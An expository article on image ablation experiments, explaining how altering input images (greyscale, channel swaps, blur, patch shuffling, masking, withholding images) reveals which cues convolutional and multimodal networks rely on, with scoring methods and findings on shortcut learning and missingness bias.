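# Image ablation experiments: altering input images to find out what convolutional networks learn

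## What is an image ablation experiment?

An image ablation experiment tests which properties of a picture an image-recognition network uses. The experimenter takes a set of labelled images, removes or scrambles one property, such as colour or fine detail, in all of them, keeps the labels unchanged, and measures how the network's performance changes. If a network recognises 90% of a set of photographs in colour and 70% of the same photographs in grey, it probably relied partly on colour, though how much is harder to determine than it seems. Most of these experiments concern convolutional networks, which became dominant in computer vision after 2012.

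### Images, networks and accuracy

A computer represents a photograph as a set of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three intensities, one each for red, green and blue, and each intensity lies between 0 and 255 (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). The whole image is therefore three grids of numbers, usually called channels. A square image 224 pixels on a side, a common size in this research, contains 150,528 numbers. A grey image needs only one grid, in which 0 is black and 255 is white.

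A convolutional network uses these numbers to predict what the picture shows. Its basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network repeats this at every position in the image, and the sums form a new grid, the feature map. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, count this reuse of one filter at all locations among the key ideas of the design, because it requires far fewer weights than connecting every pixel to every unit. A filter in the first layer has separate weights for each colour channel (a 3 × 3 filter has 27 in total), so it can respond to a red-green border but not to a border of the same shape in other colours.

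*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes how a network gets from the filters' sums to a category. The network sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map. It passes the shrunken maps to the next layer of filters, which processes them much as the first layer processed the image. Because the maps shrink, later filters cover more of the picture. Early layers are usually said to respond to edges, later ones to parts of objects and the last ones to whole objects. The final layer has one unit for each category. The softmax function turns these units' scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable category is the network's answer.

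The network learns its filters through training. Its weights start out as random numbers. The network classifies a labelled image, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and training then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. ImageNet, the dataset that made these networks famous, provides more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers hold back some labelled images as a test set, and accuracy is the share of the test set that the network classifies correctly. Researchers don't specify which properties of the images the network should use, so Hadji and Wildes list "exactly what has been learned?" among the main open questions about these networks.

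### Where the word comes from

"Ablation" comes from the Latin *ablatus*, "carried away". In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. Neuroscientists have used the method ever since. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which researchers destroyed the cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, in newborn cats. They found that the brain combines the signals from the two ears well before the auditory pathways have matured.

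Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. People had built each component of a system but could not say how much it contributed to the whole. In machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" still usually means that the authors ran their system again with a component removed.

Meyes and colleagues went back to the neuroscientists' version. They trained a small, non-convolutional network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. Then they switched off its internal units one at a time, by setting all of a unit's incoming weights to zero, and retested the network. In VGG-19, a convolutional network with 16 layers of filters, they did the same to groups of similar filters, up to a quarter of a layer at once. In this method, called unit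 ablation, the experimenter keeps the images the same and disables parts of the network to learn which parts matter for which categories.

An image ablation experiment removes something from the input images and leaves the network intact. It is easy to confuse with ablating the network's units because both tend to reduce accuracy, but the two can give different results. Switching off one filter that responds to red leaves any other filters that carry colour information working, whereas a grey image deprives all of them of colour at once. Lindsay also lists the manipulation of images separately from the ablation of units. Many papers don't use the name "image ablation", so a search for it will miss much of the literature. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, call the same procedure feature suppression, and other groups just name the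 alteration they used.

### The basic alterations

Three of the standard alterations change colour, and a single pixel can show how they differ. A pixel from a ripe strawberry might have a red value of 200, a green value of 30 and a blue value of 40.

**Greyscale conversion** replaces the three numbers with a single brightness value:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights come from the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011). They add up to one, so white stays white, and green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. The strawberry pixel becomes 82. Since the network still expects three channels, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, copied the grey grid into all three, which gives (82, 82, 82). A pure red of 196 and a pure green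 of 100 both become 59, so the conversion may also erase part of a berry's outline where it lies against a leaf.

**Channel permutation** keeps each pixel's three numbers but changes which grid each one sits in. Singh and colleagues put green first, blue second and red third, which turns the strawberry pixel into (30, 40, 200), a strong blue. They call the result an incongruent image, after psychological experiments in which people had to name objects shown in the wrong colours. Three channels can be ordered in six ways, including the original. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, provides the function *permute_channels* for reordering them. Restoring the original order recovers the photograph exactly, so no information is lost. The altered images also stay fairly close to ordinary ones in their overall statistics. On STL-10, a dataset of ten categories, Singh and colleagues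 measured the gap between original and altered training images with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.1 for permuted channels and 0.3 for photographic negatives, which other researchers had used for the same purpose.

**Channel replication** copies one channel into all three places and discards the other two. Birch, Régnier and Morton used it in *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) on a network that finds prominences, which are structures of relatively cool gas suspended in the Sun's hot outer atmosphere. They made three versions of each image, one from each channel (RRR, GGG and BBB). All three versions look grey, but the shades differ. The strawberry pixel would be 200 in RRR, 30 in GGG and 40 in BBB, so the fruit would look pale in the first and nearly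 black in the other two. Experimenters can use this to find out which channel holds the information a network needs. They cannot learn this from an ordinary greyscale image, because it mixes all three channels.

The other two alterations act on the arrangement of pixels. **Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. A neighbour at horizontal distance x and vertical distance y gets a weight proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²), where σ (sigma) is the width of the blur in pixels. At σ = 2, a neighbour two pixels away counts 0.61 times as much as the centre, and one six pixels away about 0.01 times. Blur is a low-pass filter, meaning that it removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. A second setting, the kernel size, determines how large a window is averaged. A report of a blur experiment should give σ, the kernel size and the image size. Image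 size matters because σ = 2 is a mild blur on a picture 224 pixels wide and a severe one on a picture 32 pixels wide. By default, PyTorch's *GaussianBlur* draws σ at random between 0.1 and 2.0, so the user must set σ to get a fixed amount of blur.

**Patch shuffle** cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. This keeps the local detail within each square but breaks up the object's outline. Using more squares breaks up smaller structures. Burgert and colleagues used a 3 × 3 grid to break up an object's overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, to break up its parts as well.

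Each of these operations changes more than the feature it targets. Burgert and colleagues checked theirs on 800 ImageNet photographs. Blur with σ = 2 and an 11-pixel window cut the share of fine-detail energy to 31% of its original value, as intended, but the brightness gradients that mark outlines then had a correlation of only 0.58 with those in the originals. Patch shuffle on the 6 × 6 grid seemed more selective, since the gradient correlation fell to 0.15 while both measures of texture stayed at 1.00. However, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling creates artificial edges where the squares meet and can mix object with background. Both texture measures are capped at 1, so they could not have detected any extra fine detail from those edges.

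### When to alter the images

The same alteration answers different questions depending on when the network meets it.

In test-time ablation, the design that takes the least work, the experimenter trains a network on ordinary images and alters only the test set. This tests whether the network came to depend on a property that was available in training. For their main comparison, Singh and colleagues trained networks on images in natural colours and tested them on images in natural colours, in grey and in permuted colours. Birch and colleagues also used this design with their solar images.

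Altering the images throughout training tests whether a network can learn the task without the altered property. The results can differ from those of altering only the test images. A network trained in colour may do badly on grey photographs, while a second network trained on grey photographs from the start does well on them because it had to develop filters for other properties of the images. Lindsay notes that training on one kind of image degradation makes networks robust to that kind but not to new types of noise.

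The remaining design alters the images during only part of training, to test whether the effects persist after further training on ordinary images. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a smaller dataset, first with random colour changes and random channel switches, then with the images unaltered.

### How to score the result

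Suppose a network chooses among 10 categories and gets 90% of the original test images right, but only 70% of the greyscale versions. Researchers usually turn these two accuracies into a score in one of three ways.

- The drop is the original accuracy minus the altered accuracy: 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points.
- The relative accuracy is the altered accuracy divided by the original: 70/90 = 0.78. Jiang and colleagues call this retained accuracy.
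- The chance-corrected score first subtracts what pure guessing would earn, here 10%, from both figures: (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. A network reduced to guessing scores 0, and an unaffected one scores 1.

When two networks start from the same accuracy on the same test set, all three scores put them in the same order. Trouble starts when their original accuracies differ. Compare the network above (A) with a much weaker one (B) on the same task:

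| | Original | Greyscale | Drop | Relative accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Network B | 40% | 32% | 8 points | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A looks far more dependent on colour than B when we compare their drops in accuracy. The two are nearly equal in relative accuracy, with A still slightly more dependent, but the chance-corrected score reverses the order. B had less accuracy to lose, and guessing would account for a larger share of what it kept.

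Such reversals occur in real data. Burgert and colleagues tested networks with the 6 × 6 patch shuffle. A basic version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, started at 95.4% accuracy and had a relative accuracy of 0.276 after the shuffle. EfficientNet, a later design, started at 85.6% and had a relative accuracy of 0.240. ResNet-50 therefore lost about 69 percentage points and EfficientNet about 65, so ResNet-50 did worse by the drop and EfficientNet did worse by relative accuracy.

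The correction for chance matters most when there are few categories. With two categories, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% is doing no better than guessing, yet its relative accuracy is still 0.56. With 100 categories, guessing gives only 1% accuracy, so the correction hardly changes the result. Burgert and colleagues therefore used the corrected score to compare datasets with different numbers of categories.

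Accuracy cannot be calculated for some networks. The network that Birch and colleagues tested draws boxes around prominences, and there is no sensible way to count the places where it correctly drew none, so they counted the correct and false boxes in each image instead.

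## Why does accuracy not show what a network has learned?

Accuracy on an ordinary test set measures how often a network is right, but networks that decide in different ways can be equally accurate. Researchers usually collect one pool of labelled images and split it at random into training and test sets, so features that occur together in the training images also occur together in the test images. If every cow in the pool stands on grass, a network can label the cow images correctly by recognising either the cow or the grass, and its accuracy does not show which it used. The cow's outline and the grass are both cues, meaning properties of the image that help to predict its label.

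### Apples and bananas

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of apples, all red and round, and bananas, all yellow and long. A classifier that uses only colour and shape could encounter four kinds of object, but the dataset contains only two. The training data therefore determine the answer for red round objects (apple) and yellow long objects (banana), but not for yellow round or red long ones. Each of the missing kinds could be labelled apple or banana, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the data perfectly. One uses only colour, another uses only shape, and the other two combine them: "apple if it is red or round" and "apple only if it is red and round".

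All four rules score 100% on the training images and on any new images from the same pool. Even a million more photographs from that pool would not reveal which rule the network has learned, because none would show a yellow apple.

Altered images do help. Suppose the experimenter first turns the test images grey, so that the colour rule has to guess, and then swaps the colours, so that the apples are yellow and the bananas red. (A real greyscale conversion would leave yellow fruit paler than red fruit, so a network might still get by on brightness. The toy case ignores this.)

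| Rule | Original | Greyscale | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Shape only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Apple if red or round | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Apple only if red and round | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Converting the images to greyscale separates the colour rule from the shape rule, but not the shape rule from "red or round". An experimenter who stopped there would conclude that "red or round" does not use colour, even though it misclassifies every red banana. Each rule gets a different pair of scores only when the experimenter uses both alterations.

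Real photographs contain far more than two cues, and the cues agree only most of the time, so the problem is less clear-cut, but it remains. If colour gives the right label for 95% of the fruit, a rule that uses only colour scores 95%. A network that uses shape and fails on fruit photographed from odd angles might score 95% too.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this problem the name most researchers now use. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers tested it on images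 in which position no longer indicated the category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position. The network was fully connected. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which would have kept it from relying on position.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the standard test but fails under changed conditions. Other researchers use the word for the cue that the rule relies on. The field still has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), partly because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what somebody wanted the network to learn. Colour, for example, is a poor cue for recognising cars but a sensible one for recognising traffic signs.

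Geirhos and colleagues argue that people miss shortcuts because they assume that equal performance means equal strategy. Humans recognise objects mainly by shape, so when a network recognises the same objects about as well, it is easy to conclude that it uses shape too. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls apart despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the researchers controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment.

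### Same training, same score, different networks

The star-and-moon network's data were obviously ambiguous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the ambiguity also exists when nobody has deliberately built it into the data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on ordinary test data.

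"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" uses an epidemic to show that models can fit the same data equally well and still make different predictions. In the standard model, a disease spreads at rate β and an infected person stays infectious for D days. Cases at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two curves start out the same. Continuing the equations, however, gives a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once in the first epidemic and about 5% in the second.

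D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

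The spread matters more here than the low mean. If the networks had all failed on pixelated images to the same degree, they might all have learned the same bad habit from the dataset. Since they differed, the data and training procedure must not have fully determined how the networks handle pixelation, and the random seed must have made the difference. The seed mattered less for brightness changes, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

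In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for the alternatives deliberately instead of relying on chance. They defined the degree of underspecification as vol(H′)/vol(H), where H is the set of all networks that a given design allows, and H′ is the largest subset whose members all have low error on the training and validation data yet disagree almost everywhere on images from a different distribution. To find such networks, they trained several at once and added a penalty when any two responded to the same changes in the input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are at right angles. An input gradient lists how much a network's output would change if each input value changed slightly.

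Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer questions about photographs. The models gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. The researchers conclude that one cannot use ordinary accuracy to choose the model that will work in new conditions without also assuming which cues should count.

Later work has found larger gaps on other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often one can prove that small changes to an image will not alter the network's answer. The standard deviation of this rate across ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the ImageNet accuracy of 50 networks in earlier work.

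### Planted cues

Comparing networks trained from different random seeds shows that networks with equal scores differ, but not which cues they use. An experimenter can test for a particular cue by adding it to the images and then removing it. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, did this with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, which they enlarged to 224 pixels on a side. In one version, they changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each image, with a position and colour that depended on the category. In a second, they added black and white dots whose density depended on the category. In a third, they added faint noise that made some categories slightly lighter or darker.

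VGG-16 and ResNet-101, two standard convolutional networks, reached nearly perfect accuracy on test images with the matching cue. Without the cue, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, even though the objects were still visible. ResNet-101 did somewhat better than this in the single-pixel version. With the cue of a different category, accuracy was at or below 10% for both the pixel and the dots. A network can only do worse than guessing here by following the planted cue to the wrong category.

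For the faint noise, by contrast, removing it lowered accuracy more than swapping it did. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the networks depended on some noise being present. But the networks had never trained on clean images, so a distribution shift would also explain the result.

In another experiment, they planted the pixel in only three of the ten categories. The network learned to recognise those three from the pixel and the other seven from their ordinary content, with almost 90% accuracy on the seven. A single overall accuracy would have averaged the results of two unrelated strategies. The pixel also affected learning when it was an imperfect cue. When 90% of the training images contained it, accuracy on clean images was around 70%, compared with around 90% for a network trained without the pixel. Even a network that already classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images with nearly 90% accuracy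 switched to the pixel after further training on images that had one, and its accuracy on images with swapped pixels fell to 0%.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that real datasets can accidentally contain cues similar to deliberately hidden pixels. Photographs carry faint traces of how they were taken and stored, and these traces vary with the subject. In LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. In ImageNet, the settings of JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink image files, are weakly associated with the category. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the strength is 0.047 for the standard version with 1,000 categories and 0.067 for a larger version.

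To test the effect of a stronger association between category and compression settings, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of settings, gave each category its own combination, and varied how often an image received it. As the association grew stronger, ResNet-50's accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on the original ones. They also trained a network on a version of ImageNet with no such association. They could predict an image's compression settings from this network's internal activity only slightly better than chance, and less well than from a network trained on the original ImageNet. The weak association in the original images had apparently affected what that network learned.

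In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the closest real counterpart to the apples and bananas. They trained small convolutional networks to name four shapes, each of which usually came with its own texture. One network trained on these images throughout, while another started on shapes with random textures. The first network hardly learned shape, although its ordinary accuracy was higher (89.4% against 87.7%). On images whose texture belonged to a different shape, it named the shape correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the second network.

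Park and colleagues also found that accuracy on test images like the training images can rise while accuracy on images with misleading textures falls. They took ten fixed ways of turning an image into numbers, from raw pixels to the internal activity of large pretrained networks, and trained a simple classifier on each to read textured handwritten digits. When the texture matched the digit in the training images no more often than chance, average accuracy was 61.7% on test images of the same kind and 58.9% on images whose texture conflicted with the digit. When the texture matched 75% of the time, the figures were 91.2% and 38.3%, and when it always matched, they were 98.7% and 0.5%.

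### Why one cue wins

If several cues predict the label, something other than accuracy must determine which the network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is the probability that the cue alone gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image.

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When both colours predicted it correctly 90% of the time, the network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels. It could still rely more on a larger circle when the circle's colour was the less reliable predictor.

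They also derived how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide two-layer network. In the derivation, a is a cue's availability and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the cue's average value to the boundary between the categories. The cue's predictivity ρ determines μ by the formula μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1), which gives 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. The network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ, so a 70% cue outweighs a 90% cue once it is about 2.4 times as available. Availability creates no such bias in a purely linear network, which does not set negative sums to zero. The derivation needs several approximations, including very little variation within each category, so the 2.4 is illustrative and does not predict the ratio for any real network.

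The pattern also held in photographs. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. When Hermann and colleagues made the background smaller or removed its colour, the network correctly classified more birds on mismatched backgrounds.

Predictivity and availability are distinct in theory but harder to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. In Waterbirds, the same measure missed a shortcut that the network learned late, after another shortcut.

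### Withholding the whole image

The most drastic image ablation removes the whole image. It has become important for multimodal models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Researchers judge these models, like the convolutional networks in the earlier experiments, by their share of correct answers on a benchmark.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six widely used visual benchmarks, but left out the images and videos without telling the models. On average, the models' accuracy was 70–80% of what it was with the images and videos included, a ratio the researchers call the mirage score. The models often described details of the missing pictures. The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions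 from the same benchmark, it outscored every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The 70–80% figure is somewhat inflated because most of the questions were multiple choice and the score does not correct for guessing. On a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Its relative accuracy was therefore 0.71, or 0.57 after correcting for the 20% expected from guessing, which is still high for a test of vision. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so the result also depends on how the image is withheld.

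Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models in two of them. GPT-5.1's microscopy score dropped to 15.4%, below the score expected from random guessing. The filter evidently also selects questions that these models tend to get wrong, so the new score isn't a pure measure of vision either. The researchers recommend it only for comparing the models whose answers were used to filter the questions.

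A benchmark can be designed to avoid most of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 free-response tasks about images and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, the model scored 6.6% and solved only four tasks on all three attempts.

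The same kind of accuracy score can therefore depend heavily on the image or hardly at all, and only the blind test shows which. Neither result shows how a model uses an image when it has one. A model that can answer without the image may still use it, much as the "red or round" rule works in grey but still responds to red, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. GPT-6 Astra's fall to 6.6% shows that it needed something in the images, which could be outlines, colours, text or anything else. A narrower ablation would be needed to find out which.

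The check is just as easy to run outside vision. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) perfectly separated real from fake news articles in a popular dataset using only the subject field and none of the text.

### Is an ablation any different?

A sceptic could object that ablation experiments have the same limitation as ordinary tests, because the experimenter still feeds in images and counts how many answers are right. If outputs cannot show what a network has learned, then outputs on grey images can't either.

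Ablations and ordinary tests both measure only a network's outputs, but ablations use altered inputs. D'Amour and colleagues likewise describe their stress tests as observing a predictor's outputs on specially designed inputs. In the toy case, the colour rule and the shape rule give different outputs for a yellow apple. Colour and shape are correlated in the ordinary test, which contains no yellow apples, so it can't distinguish the two rules. An experimenter who swaps the colours sets one cue independently of the other, which produces inputs for which the rules give different outputs. In this way, Birch and colleagues could expose a dependence on colour that their solar detector's ordinary scores had not revealed.

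Ablation experiments can only show whether a network relies on the cues that somebody thinks to test. Testing a network on grey images, for example, would not show that it relies on traces of JPEG compression. The experiments also assume that the alteration changes the intended cue and little else, which is rarely entirely true of blurring an image or shuffling its patches.

Even a perfect set of ablations would establish only which inputs affect a network's answers. Two networks could respond identically to every possible image, altered or not, even if one represented colour in a single filter and the other spread it over twenty. No test that works through the images could tell them apart, but switching off that single filter would. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit for their own results: withholding the images showed that the models could do without them, but how the models produced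 their answers can only be inferred.

Accuracy also does not show how a network learned over the course of training. Park and colleagues could attribute the gap between their two networks, 5.6% against 81.2% on conflicting images, to the early training because they had controlled it. Someone given only the finished second network could establish that it relies mostly on shape, but could not tell whether it had started on random textures or had never seen a texture that predicted anything.

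## What does a fall in accuracy after an ablation mean?

Take a network trained on colour photographs that classifies 90% of new ones correctly, but only 60% once they are grey. It is tempting to conclude that colour accounted for the missing 30 percentage points. But at least four things could have lowered the score, alone or together:

- The network relied on colour, and the grey images no longer contain it.
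- The grey images are unlike anything in the training set. The first filters learned from three channels that differ and now receive three identical ones. This distribution shift can lower accuracy even if the images still contain enough information to classify them.
- The alteration damaged other cues too, such as the outline of a berry against a leaf.
- The alteration added something, such as the seams between shuffled squares or the hard edge of a black mask, and the network treated it as evidence for a wrong category.

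Of these causes, the experimenter set out to measure only reliance on colour. How much the others matter depends on the alteration. Greyscale conversion adds hardly any edges, whereas covering parts of a picture with black adds many, so masking experiments provide the clearest measurements of how misleading a drop in accuracy can be.

### Black squares that look like crosswords

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes part of an image has to replace it with other pixel values, usually black or grey. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested how this affects ResNet-50. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares and blacked out more and more of the squares.

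When black squares covered half of each image, the network's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. If the squares had only removed information, the wrong answers should have stayed fairly close to the right ones. Even with a quarter of the image black, the network's new answers had little to do with the picture. Its answers also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues covered the least important squares first. They call this distortion missingness bias. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave much the same result. Heavy blur (σ = 10) reduced the bias, but people could still roughly tell what the blurred images showed, so the blur had not removed the content.

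The researchers compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into squares and processes them as a set, so an experimenter can leave some out. The transformer kept most of its original answers even when large parts of the image were missing. The images evidently still contained useful information, but the transformer's success doesn't prove that ResNet-50, a different network, could have used it.

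Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, closed this gap by changing how ResNet-50 processes a masked image, without changing its weights. At every layer, their method fills a thin border inside the mask with averages of the neighbouring values, to avoid a sharp edge, and discards values that depend only on the masked region. With half of the squares removed at random, the network still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly. Averaged over all amounts of masking, its accuracy was about 58%, compared with 24% for grey squares and 18% for black ones. Most of the drop in accuracy with grey and black squares was therefore caused by the squares themselves rather than by the loss of what they covered. When the removed squares were filled with black, removing them at random reduced accuracy more than removing the most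 important ones first (18% against 34%). Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the pattern, because scattered black squares look like a crossword, while the important squares tend to form one patch.

Masking artefacts can also hide a drop in accuracy, because the shape of a mask can reveal the missing object. A black hole shaped like sunglasses, for example, suggests that the object was a pair of sunglasses. To measure this effect, the researchers cut each object-shaped mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners, which kept the masked area and fill colour but broke up the shape. Ordinary black and grey masks helped the network identify sunglasses and obelisks. For other categories, these masks made the drop too large, partly because the network often mistook a prairie grouse behind a black mask for a black grouse.

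*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) applies a simple measure of this bias to medical data. Let p be the share of original images that the network assigns to a category, and q the share of altered images. The bias is the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all categories, which is zero if the shares stay the same. If the shares for two categories changed from 50/50 to 90/10, for example, the bias would be 0.37. The measure detects skewed answers but can miss other losses of accuracy, because a network that guessed evenly between these two categories on the altered images would also score zero.

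Sridhar and colleagues found that a brain-scan classifier became more likely to predict "healthy" when they masked parts of the scans, even if the tumour remained visible. Without changing the network, they fitted a linear correction to its output scores, which worked about as well as retraining and sometimes better. The scores for masked images must therefore still have contained much of the evidence for the right answer. But they fitted the correction to reproduce the network's predictions on unmasked images, so fitting it was itself a small amount of extra training.

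### Remove and retrain

If accuracy falls because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network, one remedy is to train a new network on images altered in the same way as the test images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

ROAR (remove and retrain) checks importance maps, which score every pixel for its influence on a network's answer. It ranks the pixels of each training and test image by these scores, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a new network from random weights on the altered images. If the map identified the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly. The researchers trained five networks for each condition and compared every map with a random choice of pixels.

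The best argument for retraining came from replacing pixels at random. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

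Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example had 16 features, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and its label was whether z was positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four places, so only four features carry any information about z. The term d·η is noise that all 16 features share in different proportions, and ε is a little extra noise. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, the twelve uninformative ones first. Without refitting, accuracy soon fell, as if those twelve mattered. With refitting, it did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative four.

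They count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the goal is to find where the information lies. But the formula shows why the original model lost accuracy. The shared noise is typically about ten times as large as the signal in each informative feature. A linear model can estimate that noise from the twelve "uninformative" features and subtract it from the other four, so its answers depend on all 16. Removing the twelve disrupts this subtraction in the original model. A refitted model can do without them because it can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

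### Why a new network answers a different question

Retraining measures whether the remaining information is enough for a new network, not what information the original network used, and the two can differ greatly.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. One category paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, learned to separate the categories perfectly. When the researchers gave each image a random digit, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. When they gave it a random photograph instead, neither the accuracy nor the distribution of the networks' scores changed, which showed that all four had not used the vehicles. Yet a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.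 An experimenter who removed the digits and retrained would therefore see accuracy fall by less than five points, and might conclude that the digits hardly mattered even though the original network had relied on them entirely.

In another of their experiments, retraining would be misleading, because accuracy rises when networks are retrained without the one cue they relied on. They gave small fully connected networks one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complex cues that were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and got about 95% of test examples right. Networks trained without that cue got 100%.

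Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose importance map they are testing, and Jain and colleagues call it a surrogate whose behaviour may not carry over to the original. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than it tests a particular model.

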